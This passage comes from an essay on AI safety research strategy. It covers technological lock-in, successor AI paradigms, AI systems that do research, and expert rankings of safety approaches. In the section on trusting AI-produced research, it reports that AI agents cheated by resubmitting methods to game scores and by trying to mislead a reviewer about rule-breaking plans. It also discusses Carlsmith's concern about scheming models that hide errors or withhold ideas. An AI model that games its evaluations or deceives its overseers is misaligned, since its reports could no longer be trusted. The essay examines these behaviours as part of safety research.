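Arthur also showed that a market can choose badly when everyone has the same tastes. In one example, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. But B would have caught up after 30 adoptions, and later adopters would have been better off with it. A safer way of building AI might be like B and look weak mainly because nobody has spent much on it, or it might just be weak, and its early performance would look the same in both cases.

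The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in the 1990s that such mistakes seldom last when someone could profit from correcting them. The owner of B can sell it at a loss until it catches up, then raise the price. This strategy works less well for safety, because most of the benefit of a safer AI goes to people who never pay the developer.

### Light-water reactors

Robin Cowan applied Arthur's ideas to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. Cowan reported that many people considered this light-water design inferior to rivals that used heavy water or gas, and he attributed its success to its early lead.

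Light water gained its lead because the US Navy, which needed a compact submarine reactor quickly, chose it and paid for years of development. When the American government wanted a civilian power station in the 1950s, light water was the design its engineers knew best. The government then promoted it in Europe, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, often at a loss. By the time heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors were ready to compete, utilities could buy a light-water plant from firms that had already built several. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

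In Arthur's terms, the Navy was the early adopter, and it chose for reasons largely unrelated to civilian power. Later attempts at a safer reactor show how long the disadvantage can last. Engineers have worked since the 1950s on gas-cooled reactors whose fuel tolerates very high temperatures. At a demonstration plant in China in 2023, operators cut off the cooling and the reactors cooled down on their own. Such reactors still supply a negligible share of the world's nuclear power.

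It is hard to prove that light water was the worse choice. Nobody built its rivals in comparable numbers, so we can only guess what they would cost after fifty years of experience. Gietelink Oldenziel raised the same problem about electric cars. He pointed out that batteries stored about five times as much energy for their weight in 2020 as in 1990. An electric car of 1910 may have lost to petrol cars simply because it couldn't go far, and not, as some people think, partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. The reactor case also shows that a committed government can keep an alternative alive, as Canada did with its heavy-water design, which it exported.

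### How solar power became cheap

The participants treated solar power as the most promising example of success. Gietelink Oldenziel doubted even this example because solar supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. In response, Oliver Habryka cited a figure of about 40% for renewables in the European Union. The two figures measure different things, because electricity is only part of the energy people use. The table compares the claims with data from the energy think tank Ember, the EU's statistical office and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

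| Claim in the discussion | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Solar supplies about 2% of the world's energy | Roughly right: 1–3% in 2024, depending on the method of counting. Its share of electricity was about 7% in 2024 and nearly 9% in the first half of 2025 |
| Renewables supply about 40% of the EU's energy | They supplied about 47% of its electricity in 2024, but only about a quarter of all the energy it used |
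| Wind power will probably never compete without large subsidies | Onshore wind was the cheapest source of new electricity in 2024, at 3.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour |

IRENA's figures leave out most of the cost of maintaining the power supply when the wind drops, so Gietelink Oldenziel had a point about balancing the grid. He was also right that solar has not solved climate change, as fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. But the trend is strongly against him. Ember found that solar generation doubled in the three years to 2024.

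His more important claim was that subsidies probably had a small effect compared with ordinary technological progress. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT tested something close to this in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They identified factors that determine the cost of a solar panel, such as the price of silicon and the share of sunlight the panel converts into electricity, and calculated how much each contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. They traced these changes to research, larger factories and manufacturing experience. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market, and much of the rest to publicly funded research.

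This is good evidence that policy mattered a great deal, although it isn't an experiment. The result depends on how small the market would have been without government support, which nobody can observe. Past data suggest that the price of panels falls by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles, or

$$C(x) = C_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-0.32},$$

where $x$ is the total made so far, and $C_0$ is the price when that total was $x_0$. A thousandfold increase, about ten doublings, cuts the price to 11% of its starting level. Subsidies that bring those doublings forward also bring the lower price forward. Without them, solar would probably have become cheap much later.

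Solar power's early supporters, including several governments, mainly had goals other than protecting the climate. Its first important customers, in the late 1950s, were satellite builders, who had few other ways to get power in orbit. American research grew after the 1973 oil crisis because the government wanted to import less oil. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories to meet the demand. Governments helped a cleaner technology replace a stronger one, but it took about forty years.

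CFCs, the refrigerator and aerosol chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are closer to what Demski had in mind. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, and governments agreed to limit CFCs the following year. The prospect of substitutes made a treaty easier to accept, as Demski would expect, though the threat of a treaty also gave companies a reason to develop them.

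### Chips, software and scale

AI has a parallel to the case of the Navy's submarine. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than other ideas. Researchers had the main ingredients of modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. The chips that eventually made them practical were developed for video games. Hooker cites a 2012 Google network that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, other researchers did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

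Chip makers now design their products around the operations that neural networks use most, which puts other methods at a disadvantage. Designing a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes years, so nobody will do it for a method that has not yet succeeded. OpenAI's readable weight-sparse models are at this disadvantage. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying full grids of numbers, and save little time when zeros are scattered through the grid. This is partly why these models need so much more computation than ordinary ones.

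Money can overcome some of this. In an invented example, a safer method costs three times as much as the current one for the same performance, and each becomes 20% cheaper whenever total spending on it doubles. If the current method did not improve, the safer one would close the gap after about five more doublings. If spending on the current method doubles every year, spending on the safer one has to double twice a year to close the gap within five years. Demski was optimistic about funding. He argued that developers know roughly what a training run of a given size costs, so the difficulty is raising the money, and that a strong enough case for safety might raise it. The largest grants so far, such as LawZero's for Scientist AI, are far smaller than the amount needed.

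Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a different reason for pessimism in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while. Each time, a more general method based on search or learning overtook those systems as computing became cheaper. Designs that need people to write a detailed model of the world, or to specify how a system should reason, resemble the systems that were overtaken.

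Sutton's lesson doesn't apply to every safer method. He compared methods that improve with more computation with methods that don't, but two methods could both improve with computation while one is much safer. Scientist AI, for example, would also learn from data with a large network. Demski suggested an architecture close to today's that would learn a model of its surroundings and plan with it, instead of being rewarded for whole chains of reasoning. He expected it to be more transparent, but called the idea "super speculative".

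Safer methods also differ in how much developers would have to replace. One participant in the thread expected a competitive version of infra-Bayesianism to be a change to the reinforcement stage that makes a model more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Developers could adopt that almost as easily as they adopted RLHF. Kosoy didn't accept this goal, because she doesn't think a safer language-model agent is a workable route to aligned AI. *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists three ways to make AI more transparent: a new paradigm, interpretability, and "open agency", in which people build more transparent agents out of networks they still can't read. Open agency could use existing chips and models, so it would avoid most of the hardware problem. It still has to compete with agents that aren't divided into readable parts, and those agents may be faster and cheaper to run.

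### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Replacing a stronger AI with a weaker one is harder in one respect than replacing coal with solar power. Electricity from a solar panel does the same work as electricity from coal, so buyers gave up very little by switching once panels were cheap enough. A weaker AI gives its users worse answers, and a government or company in a race may care more about the lost ability than about any saving. A subsidy can make up for a higher price, but it is much harder to compensate a country that thinks its rival will gain a military advantage.

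In another respect, displacing a stronger method may be easier than in Arthur's model, where buyers are numerous and none of them affects the outcome much. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they use chips from very few suppliers. If those companies agreed on a safer method, or a few governments required it, adoption would not have to spread one buyer at a time. Arthur's model can't predict whether the companies would agree, because its buyers never negotiate.

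People also had time to learn from the earlier technologies. Scientists measured the hole in the ozone layer, and governments then acted while the damage was still reversible. One participant in the thread called AI a "trapdoor", because a serious enough mistake might remove the chance to try again. If so, developers would have to switch to a safer method based on warnings and theory, before the kind of accident that usually changes people's minds.

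The historical cases can't give a success rate either, because they are only the ones people remembered when Gietelink Oldenziel asked for examples. Nobody has a list of all the attempts to replace a harmful technology with a safer and weaker one, including those that failed early and went unrecorded. The cases do show that such a replacement is possible with large and lasting support, and that support helps far more before a rival has built up its lead.

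### Influencing the next method early

This suggests that if another method is going to replace today's anyway, safety researchers could instead try to shape it while it still has few users. In Arthur's model, a new technology good enough to restart the competition puts everyone back near the beginning, where ten extra adopters matter.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects this to happen. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) he divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from experience. The other, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides innate drives such as hunger, pain and concern for other people, which determine what a person learns to want. He expects a future AI to combine a similar learning system with a reward function that its programmers write. Nobody knows what to put in that function to make the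 AI care about people, so he is trying to work out how the brain's social drives make people care about each other.

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will fall short of full human ability and that a brain-like method will overtake them. He also thinks the new method could go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work. If he is right, researchers who wait until the method attracts attention will be too late. Starting early is also risky, because anyone who figures out how the learning system works may also help people build it. Byrnes therefore prefers to study the drives, which he thinks would help safety much more than capabilities.

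Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also expects language models to reach a limit, and has a more concrete alternative. His systems turn their input into a compact summary and learn to predict the next summary, rather than the next word or every pixel of a video. This lets them ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

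LeCun says his approach would also be safer, because the system would choose its actions by minimising costs that its designers set:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \Bigl[\,C_{\text{task}}\bigl(\hat s(a)\bigr) + \sum_k G_k\bigl(\hat s(a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\hat s(a)$ is the outcome the system predicts for the plan $a$, $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far that outcome is from finishing the task, and each $G_k$ is a guardrail. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail whose value becomes very large if its knife gets near a person. A user couldn't talk the robot out of this rule the way a jailbreak gets around a chatbot's training. But Byrnes replied in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write cost functions that make a very capable system care about people. A system that plans well would also find plans that its guardrails fail to rule out, as MIRI's imaginary diamond maker would. The method makes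 the goal easier to see, but the designers still have to choose it correctly.

### How likely a successor is after 2026

*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* gives a reason to expect that current training will stall. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks works only where answers are easy to check, and Ruthenis argues that the skills it teaches don't carry over well to other fields. Some people reply that AI research is easy to check, so models could learn to improve their own training. Ruthenis answers that such models would become very good at what researchers already do. He argues that they would reach the limits of the current approach sooner, which would be enough only if that approach could produce human-level AI.

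So far the current method has held up well. The leading models of 2026 still come from pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Gains in programming and mathematics don't refute Ruthenis, because checks work best in those fields. But developers are also training on less tidy material, such as the samples of office work in GPT-6 Astra's data, and every gain there makes his position harder to defend. LeCun's published results are mostly about video and robots, where language models were never strongest, so they don't yet show that his method could replace language models.

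Byrnes's forecast is harder to test. If a brain-like method would look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous, its absence from 2026 products is only weak evidence against it. But the same reasoning applies to almost any neglected method, so it is no reason to prefer his candidate to LeCun's or to one that nobody has proposed.

Christiano argued in 2016 that having to guess a future design slows research by only a limited amount. It least slows research that would be useful for several possible successors. Byrnes's work on reward functions is a good example, since someone must also decide the costs for LeCun's planner. Working on the details of one candidate is much riskier until somebody shows that the candidate works at scale, and by then, if Byrnes is right, there may be very little time left to influence it.

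## AI systems that do research, and how they affect the choice, 2025 to 2026

How long a research strategy takes depends on who does the research, and AI systems now do some of it. This may weaken the usual objection to the slower strategies, which is that they won't be ready in time.

However, AI speeds up capabilities research too. Suppose that at today's pace a theory needs 15 more years and dangerous AI is 5 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times faster, the theory takes 5 years, but dangerous AI arrives in 20 months. The theory is ready first only if

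$$\frac{s_T}{s_C} > \frac{15}{5} = 3,$$

where $s_T$ and $s_C$ are the factors by which AI speeds up the theory and capabilities research. A slow strategy therefore gains only if AI helps it much more than it helps capabilities research.

### Proofs by the hundred

Some of the fastest progress has been in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

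The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may have lost marks on faulty problems. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

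The people who set those problems already knew the answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open questions, all by an unreleased model (OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, and the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, and they very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000.

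About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release, because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two, which relied on it (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions may contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

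A person also needs to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the problem people care about, because Lean checks only that the steps prove the statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed this match for the 372 results.

Outside researchers have looked more closely at two other proofs by OpenAI's models. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). The other shows that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code,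 about a million lines long, addressed the right problem. The committee wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). People can therefore accept a proof they don't fully understand, provided they can check what it proves.

### Two tests of AI researchers

Alignment experiments have also sped up, at least where people could supply a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study involving Anthropic, tested AI agents as researchers on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, described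 it in a short paper and trained a small open model for about half an hour. Before the training run, another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.

A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. On each test it measured the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved,

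$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}},$$

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, with two tests, shares of 90% and 10% give 30% rather than the ordinary average of 50%, and failing to improve either test gives zero. This discourages methods that fix one test and neglect the others.

The best methods reduced all ten problems, improved results on a test the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one test, the gains did not carry over to the unseen test. So the agents' success depended partly on people having chosen a varied set of tests.

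For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by 3 points through chance, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The study does show that agents can cheaply produce many promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

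In an early trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising for that audit, so the 65% may overstate how well its method works in general.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions without a score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The original authors reviewed the agent-written papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

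The lower-scoring paper was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that internal signals offered no advantage. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their model budget unused.

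Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. When they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways, but GPT-6 Astra came out later and may do better.

Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The tasks differed in several ways, but the most important difference was probably feedback. Chen's agents found out within an hour or two whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether their research was any good.

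### Why checkable work speeds up first

Developers can use a reliable check to reward correct answers in training, and users can have the finished model try a problem many times and keep the answers that pass it.

Suppose an AI solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. With a perfect checker, 150 attempts give a 95% chance of finding a correct answer. A human reviewer who accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones would accept about three correct answers and seven wrong ones from the same 150 attempts. More attempts would add answers of both kinds, and the reviewer still couldn't tell which to use.

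In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number-go-up" research by checking whether a measurement improved, normal science by checking whether an experiment or a piece of mathematics is sound, and conceptual research by little more than thinking about it. He thinks much of alignment is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but capabilities research includes more number-go-up work. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research at least as much as safety research.

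Each strategy has some work that AI systems can do against a reliable check.

| Strategy | What a program or experiment can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic alignment | Whether training improves a safety test | Whether the tests cover the failures that matter |
| Interpretability | Whether an explanation predicts a network's activity | Whether it leaves out something dangerous |
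| Guaranteed safe AI | Whether a certificate is valid | Whether the world model and specification are right |
| Mathematics for trained networks | Proofs, and the accuracy of estimates | Whether the assumptions fit frontier models |
| Agent foundations | Proofs, and counterexamples to a definition | Whether the definition captures what people mean |

Prosaic alignment gains the most in the short term because it already has many tests. But the objection that there isn't enough time was always mainly about the slower strategies. Among these, the mathematical ones have an advantage over capabilities research because researchers don't have to wait for a large training run to prove something. How much this helps depends on how much of the remaining work is proof.

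### Whether choosing a definition is checkable

For most open problems in agent foundations, researchers still have to find the right precise statement to prove, as Garrabrant and his colleagues did when they defined good beliefs about mathematics as those that no trader can exploit. A proof checker won't detect a badly chosen statement. In Wentworth's example of the leaky device, a Lean proof that the signal has zero correlation with the secret would be valid, but an eavesdropper could still learn the secret.

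Ruthenis argued in 2026 that current methods won't speed up this kind of work much. He thought AI's mathematical results, including Navier–Stokes, had involved long and difficult constructions but no new concepts. He expected AI to improve at conceptual work only as fast as companies could hire experts to provide examples. He found it suggestive that a model had solved a problem as big as Navier–Stokes before any model had produced even a small conceptual insight.

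One reply in the same discussion was that a conceptual discovery may just be a long series of small discoveries of the kind AI systems already make. If so, models would close the gap as they learned from their own discoveries, without needing a fundamentally different ability. Ruthenis accepted that if models could keep improving at conceptual mathematics, they might also invent better ways to build AI.

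The mathematical results provide some evidence for each side. Leech and colleagues report that most of OpenAI's 372 results are general proofs and only 78 are counterexamples, so models do more than search for clever examples. But a general proof can still rely on existing ideas. Scientific American reported that experts found that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's earlier collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

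The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. For the other half of the problem, about the masses of particles, he knows of no such groundwork and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Agent foundations probably has more problems of this second kind, for which nobody has worked out an approach.

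AI systems may already choose some research questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the problems it worked on, because the problems were so specialised, but Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked. People have still had to recognise what a result is worth. In December, outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also settles a problem about the limits of computer circuits that is harder than the one the model had been working on (Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*).

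Researchers can at least partly check whether a definition is a good one. An AI could search for cases where a proposed definition gives a result that people clearly don't want, such as the agent that satisfies MIRI's off-switch formula but builds a helper that ignores the switch. Such cases are hard to find but easy to confirm, so researchers could reject bad definitions much faster than MIRI did. A definition that survives the search could still be wrong, particularly if it concerns human values, because people disagree about which results are unwanted. AI therefore weakens the objection that agent foundations would take too long, but less than AI's record in mathematics suggests.

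### Whether people could trust the results

An AI system that does safety research may itself be misaligned. Chen and colleagues caught AI agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

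Carlsmith worries most about scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims to gain power. Such a model could put errors into its research or withhold its best ideas. He considers three possible answers: scheming might not arise in the models people use for this work, developers might detect and prevent it, or they might get good research out of a scheming model anyway. He finds the last option "quite scary" because people would have to judge the research itself very reliably.

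Carlsmith would start with experiments, because people can check those best. AI systems could use them to improve lie detection, methods for supervising AI, and knowledge of how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. People would then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research. He thinks this has a real chance of working if developers allow enough time, which may mean slowing capabilities research.

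Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if no model is scheming. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Many pieces of research can also share the same error. In an invented example, developers start out thinking a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten AI-written papers then each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption, they may be worth no more than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%.

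In physics, later experiments tend to expose such mistakes, but in alignment, developers might discover them only after releasing a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want AI systems that do research reliably, even on tasks people judge badly. Developers could train these systems on similar tasks with known answers, or break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example through debate. Neither approach yet has a good way to handle pieces of evidence that share a hidden flaw.

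One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* was more pessimistic, arguing that capabilities research may always be easier to automate than alignment research. The commenter reasoned that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue and try again when it fails, but only fallible people can judge alignment. Carlsmith's partial answer is that other sciences also have results that are hard to evaluate, so companies have commercial reasons to work on the problem. He admits that their solutions might come too late.

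Formal proofs avoid much of this difficulty because a program can check them regardless of who wrote them, but people still have to understand the statement being proved. The Yang–Mills committee could understand theirs because mathematicians had agreed on the problem decades earlier. Nobody has yet written a comparable statement for "this model is not deceiving its developers".

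## Comparing the strategies

Anyone committing a career or a grant has to rank these strategies, but none has a long enough track record to settle the ranking. The published rankings rest on the judgement of one person or a few dozen people.

### One mathematician's marks in 2020

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives ten research areas scores out of ten for how much a contribution would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. It also scores how neglected each area was and how neglected Andrew Critch expected it to be in 2030. Critch did not rank theory highest, although he had helped develop logical induction. He called all the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows six of the areas.

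| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences into one decision) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Most alignment research concerns one person and one AI system. Critch worried more about a world in which many people and companies each have a system that serves them well, but the combined result is a disaster. That worry helps explain his low rating of preference learning, the field that produced RLHF.

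He also thought technical research mattered mainly because it makes new rules possible. A company can tell lawmakers that a demand is unreasonable because nobody knows how to meet it, but that excuse is much weaker once someone has published a method. He gave interpretability a high mark partly because people were already demanding explanations from AI companies.

Critch thought people learned more about the risks from agent foundations than from any other area on his list. One lesson is that if an AI system performs an operation a million times, one has to be 99.99994% sure that each operation is safe to be even 55% sure that all of them are. But he worried that a deep theory of decisions could also help people manipulate the public or build stronger AI.

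In his post, Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so research on reliability brings the release forward without making the released product safer. Christiano disagreed in the discussion of the post because he thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 15, and would have released it with 8 for reliability and 7 for speed. If researchers raise reliability to 9, the company can release the system with 6 for speed, so users get a safer product and get it earlier. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

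Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual marks came from unusual estimates of how large each danger was. If he was right, the table mainly reflects those estimates, and someone who judged the dangers differently would give different marks. Critch's forecasts of neglect are easier to check. He expected interpretability to become crowded by 2030, and Segerie was already complaining in 2023 that too many people were choosing it.

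### What 53 experts thought in 2025

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later surveyed a larger group. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in the areas concerned, but only 53 answered. About half of the respondents worked in universities, and most of the rest worked in companies or nonprofits.

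The respondents rated how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The *importance* statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The *tractability* statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

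| Survey area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.20 | 27 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
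| Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 68 |

Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow ranked first, and most of the other top areas involved testing for dangerous abilities. Interpretability research ranked well when it aimed to make existing methods useful, but poorly when it aimed to reverse-engineer networks. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view later in 2025.

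The respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, the area closest to guaranteed safe AI. Their ratings of its tractability had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, nearly the maximum possible on a five-point scale, so almost nobody's rating was close to the average of 3.33. Some specialists thought $10 million would achieve a great deal, and others thought it would achieve nothing.

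The order near the top could easily change. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. A fourth rating of 2 would have moved it from first place to joint eighth. Respondents also mostly rated their own fields, and people who think a field is hopeless tend to leave it.

The survey's questions put slower strategies at a disadvantage. A theory that needs ten years will seldom show measurable progress in two. Since "severe harm" starts at 100 deaths, a method that prevents one bad accident can get the same score of 5 as a method that prevents extinction. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may count against long-term work and say they wanted results that funders could act on soon. Their survey is decent evidence about how to spend $10 million quickly, but much weaker evidence about how to change the way companies build AI.

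The Singapore Consensus involved more people but does not rank anything. A committee of eight, including Bengio, drafted it from earlier lists of priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed the draft in April 2025, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI and several Chinese research institutions. It sorts the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The list is useful as evidence that competitors could agree on one. But inclusion is only a weak recommendation, because a committee looking for broad agreement has little reason to leave out any approach with respectable supporters.

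Opinions like these are probably most useful for showing where experts disagree. Nobody in the survey would be surprised to see another $10 million go to tests of dangerous abilities, but a cheap experiment that showed which half of the specialists was right about verifiable architectures could change how hundreds of millions of dollars are spent.

### Where the money and the people go

Some of the largest known grants have gone to strategies that ranked low in the survey, including up to $160 million for Resolution, up to C$300 million for LawZero and £59 million for Safeguarded AI. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues mention $25 million from Open Philanthropy for benchmarks of AI agents and a $40 million call for proposals covering 21 areas.

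These figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, most of which goes to prosaic alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Developers have commercial reasons to pay for monitoring but few to pay for a replacement for their main product, so governments and foundations may be right to fund theory and new designs.

It is harder to tell how many researchers work on each strategy. Critch estimated in 2020 that about half the world's progress in agent foundations came from MIRI, which had only a small staff working on it. O'Brien and colleagues invited roughly equal numbers of specialists in each category to their survey, but up to 16 people rated each evaluation area, while only three rated most areas of deep learning theory. Few people may work on that theory, or theorists may be less likely to answer surveys.

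### A worked ranking

An illustrative calculation shows how much a ranking depends on timelines. Score each strategy by

$$\text{value} = \text{chance of being ready} \times \text{chance of adoption} \times \text{share of the risk removed}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, a monitoring tool would remove 5% of the risk and a new mathematical foundation for building AI would remove 50%.

| | Ready | Adopted | Risk removed | Value |
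|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, if time is short | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| Tool, if time is long | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.0315 |
| Foundation, if time is short | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Foundation, if time is long | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

Let $p$ be the probability that time is long. The tool is then worth $0.021 + 0.0105\,p$ on average and the foundation $0.003 + 0.042\,p$. The two are equal when

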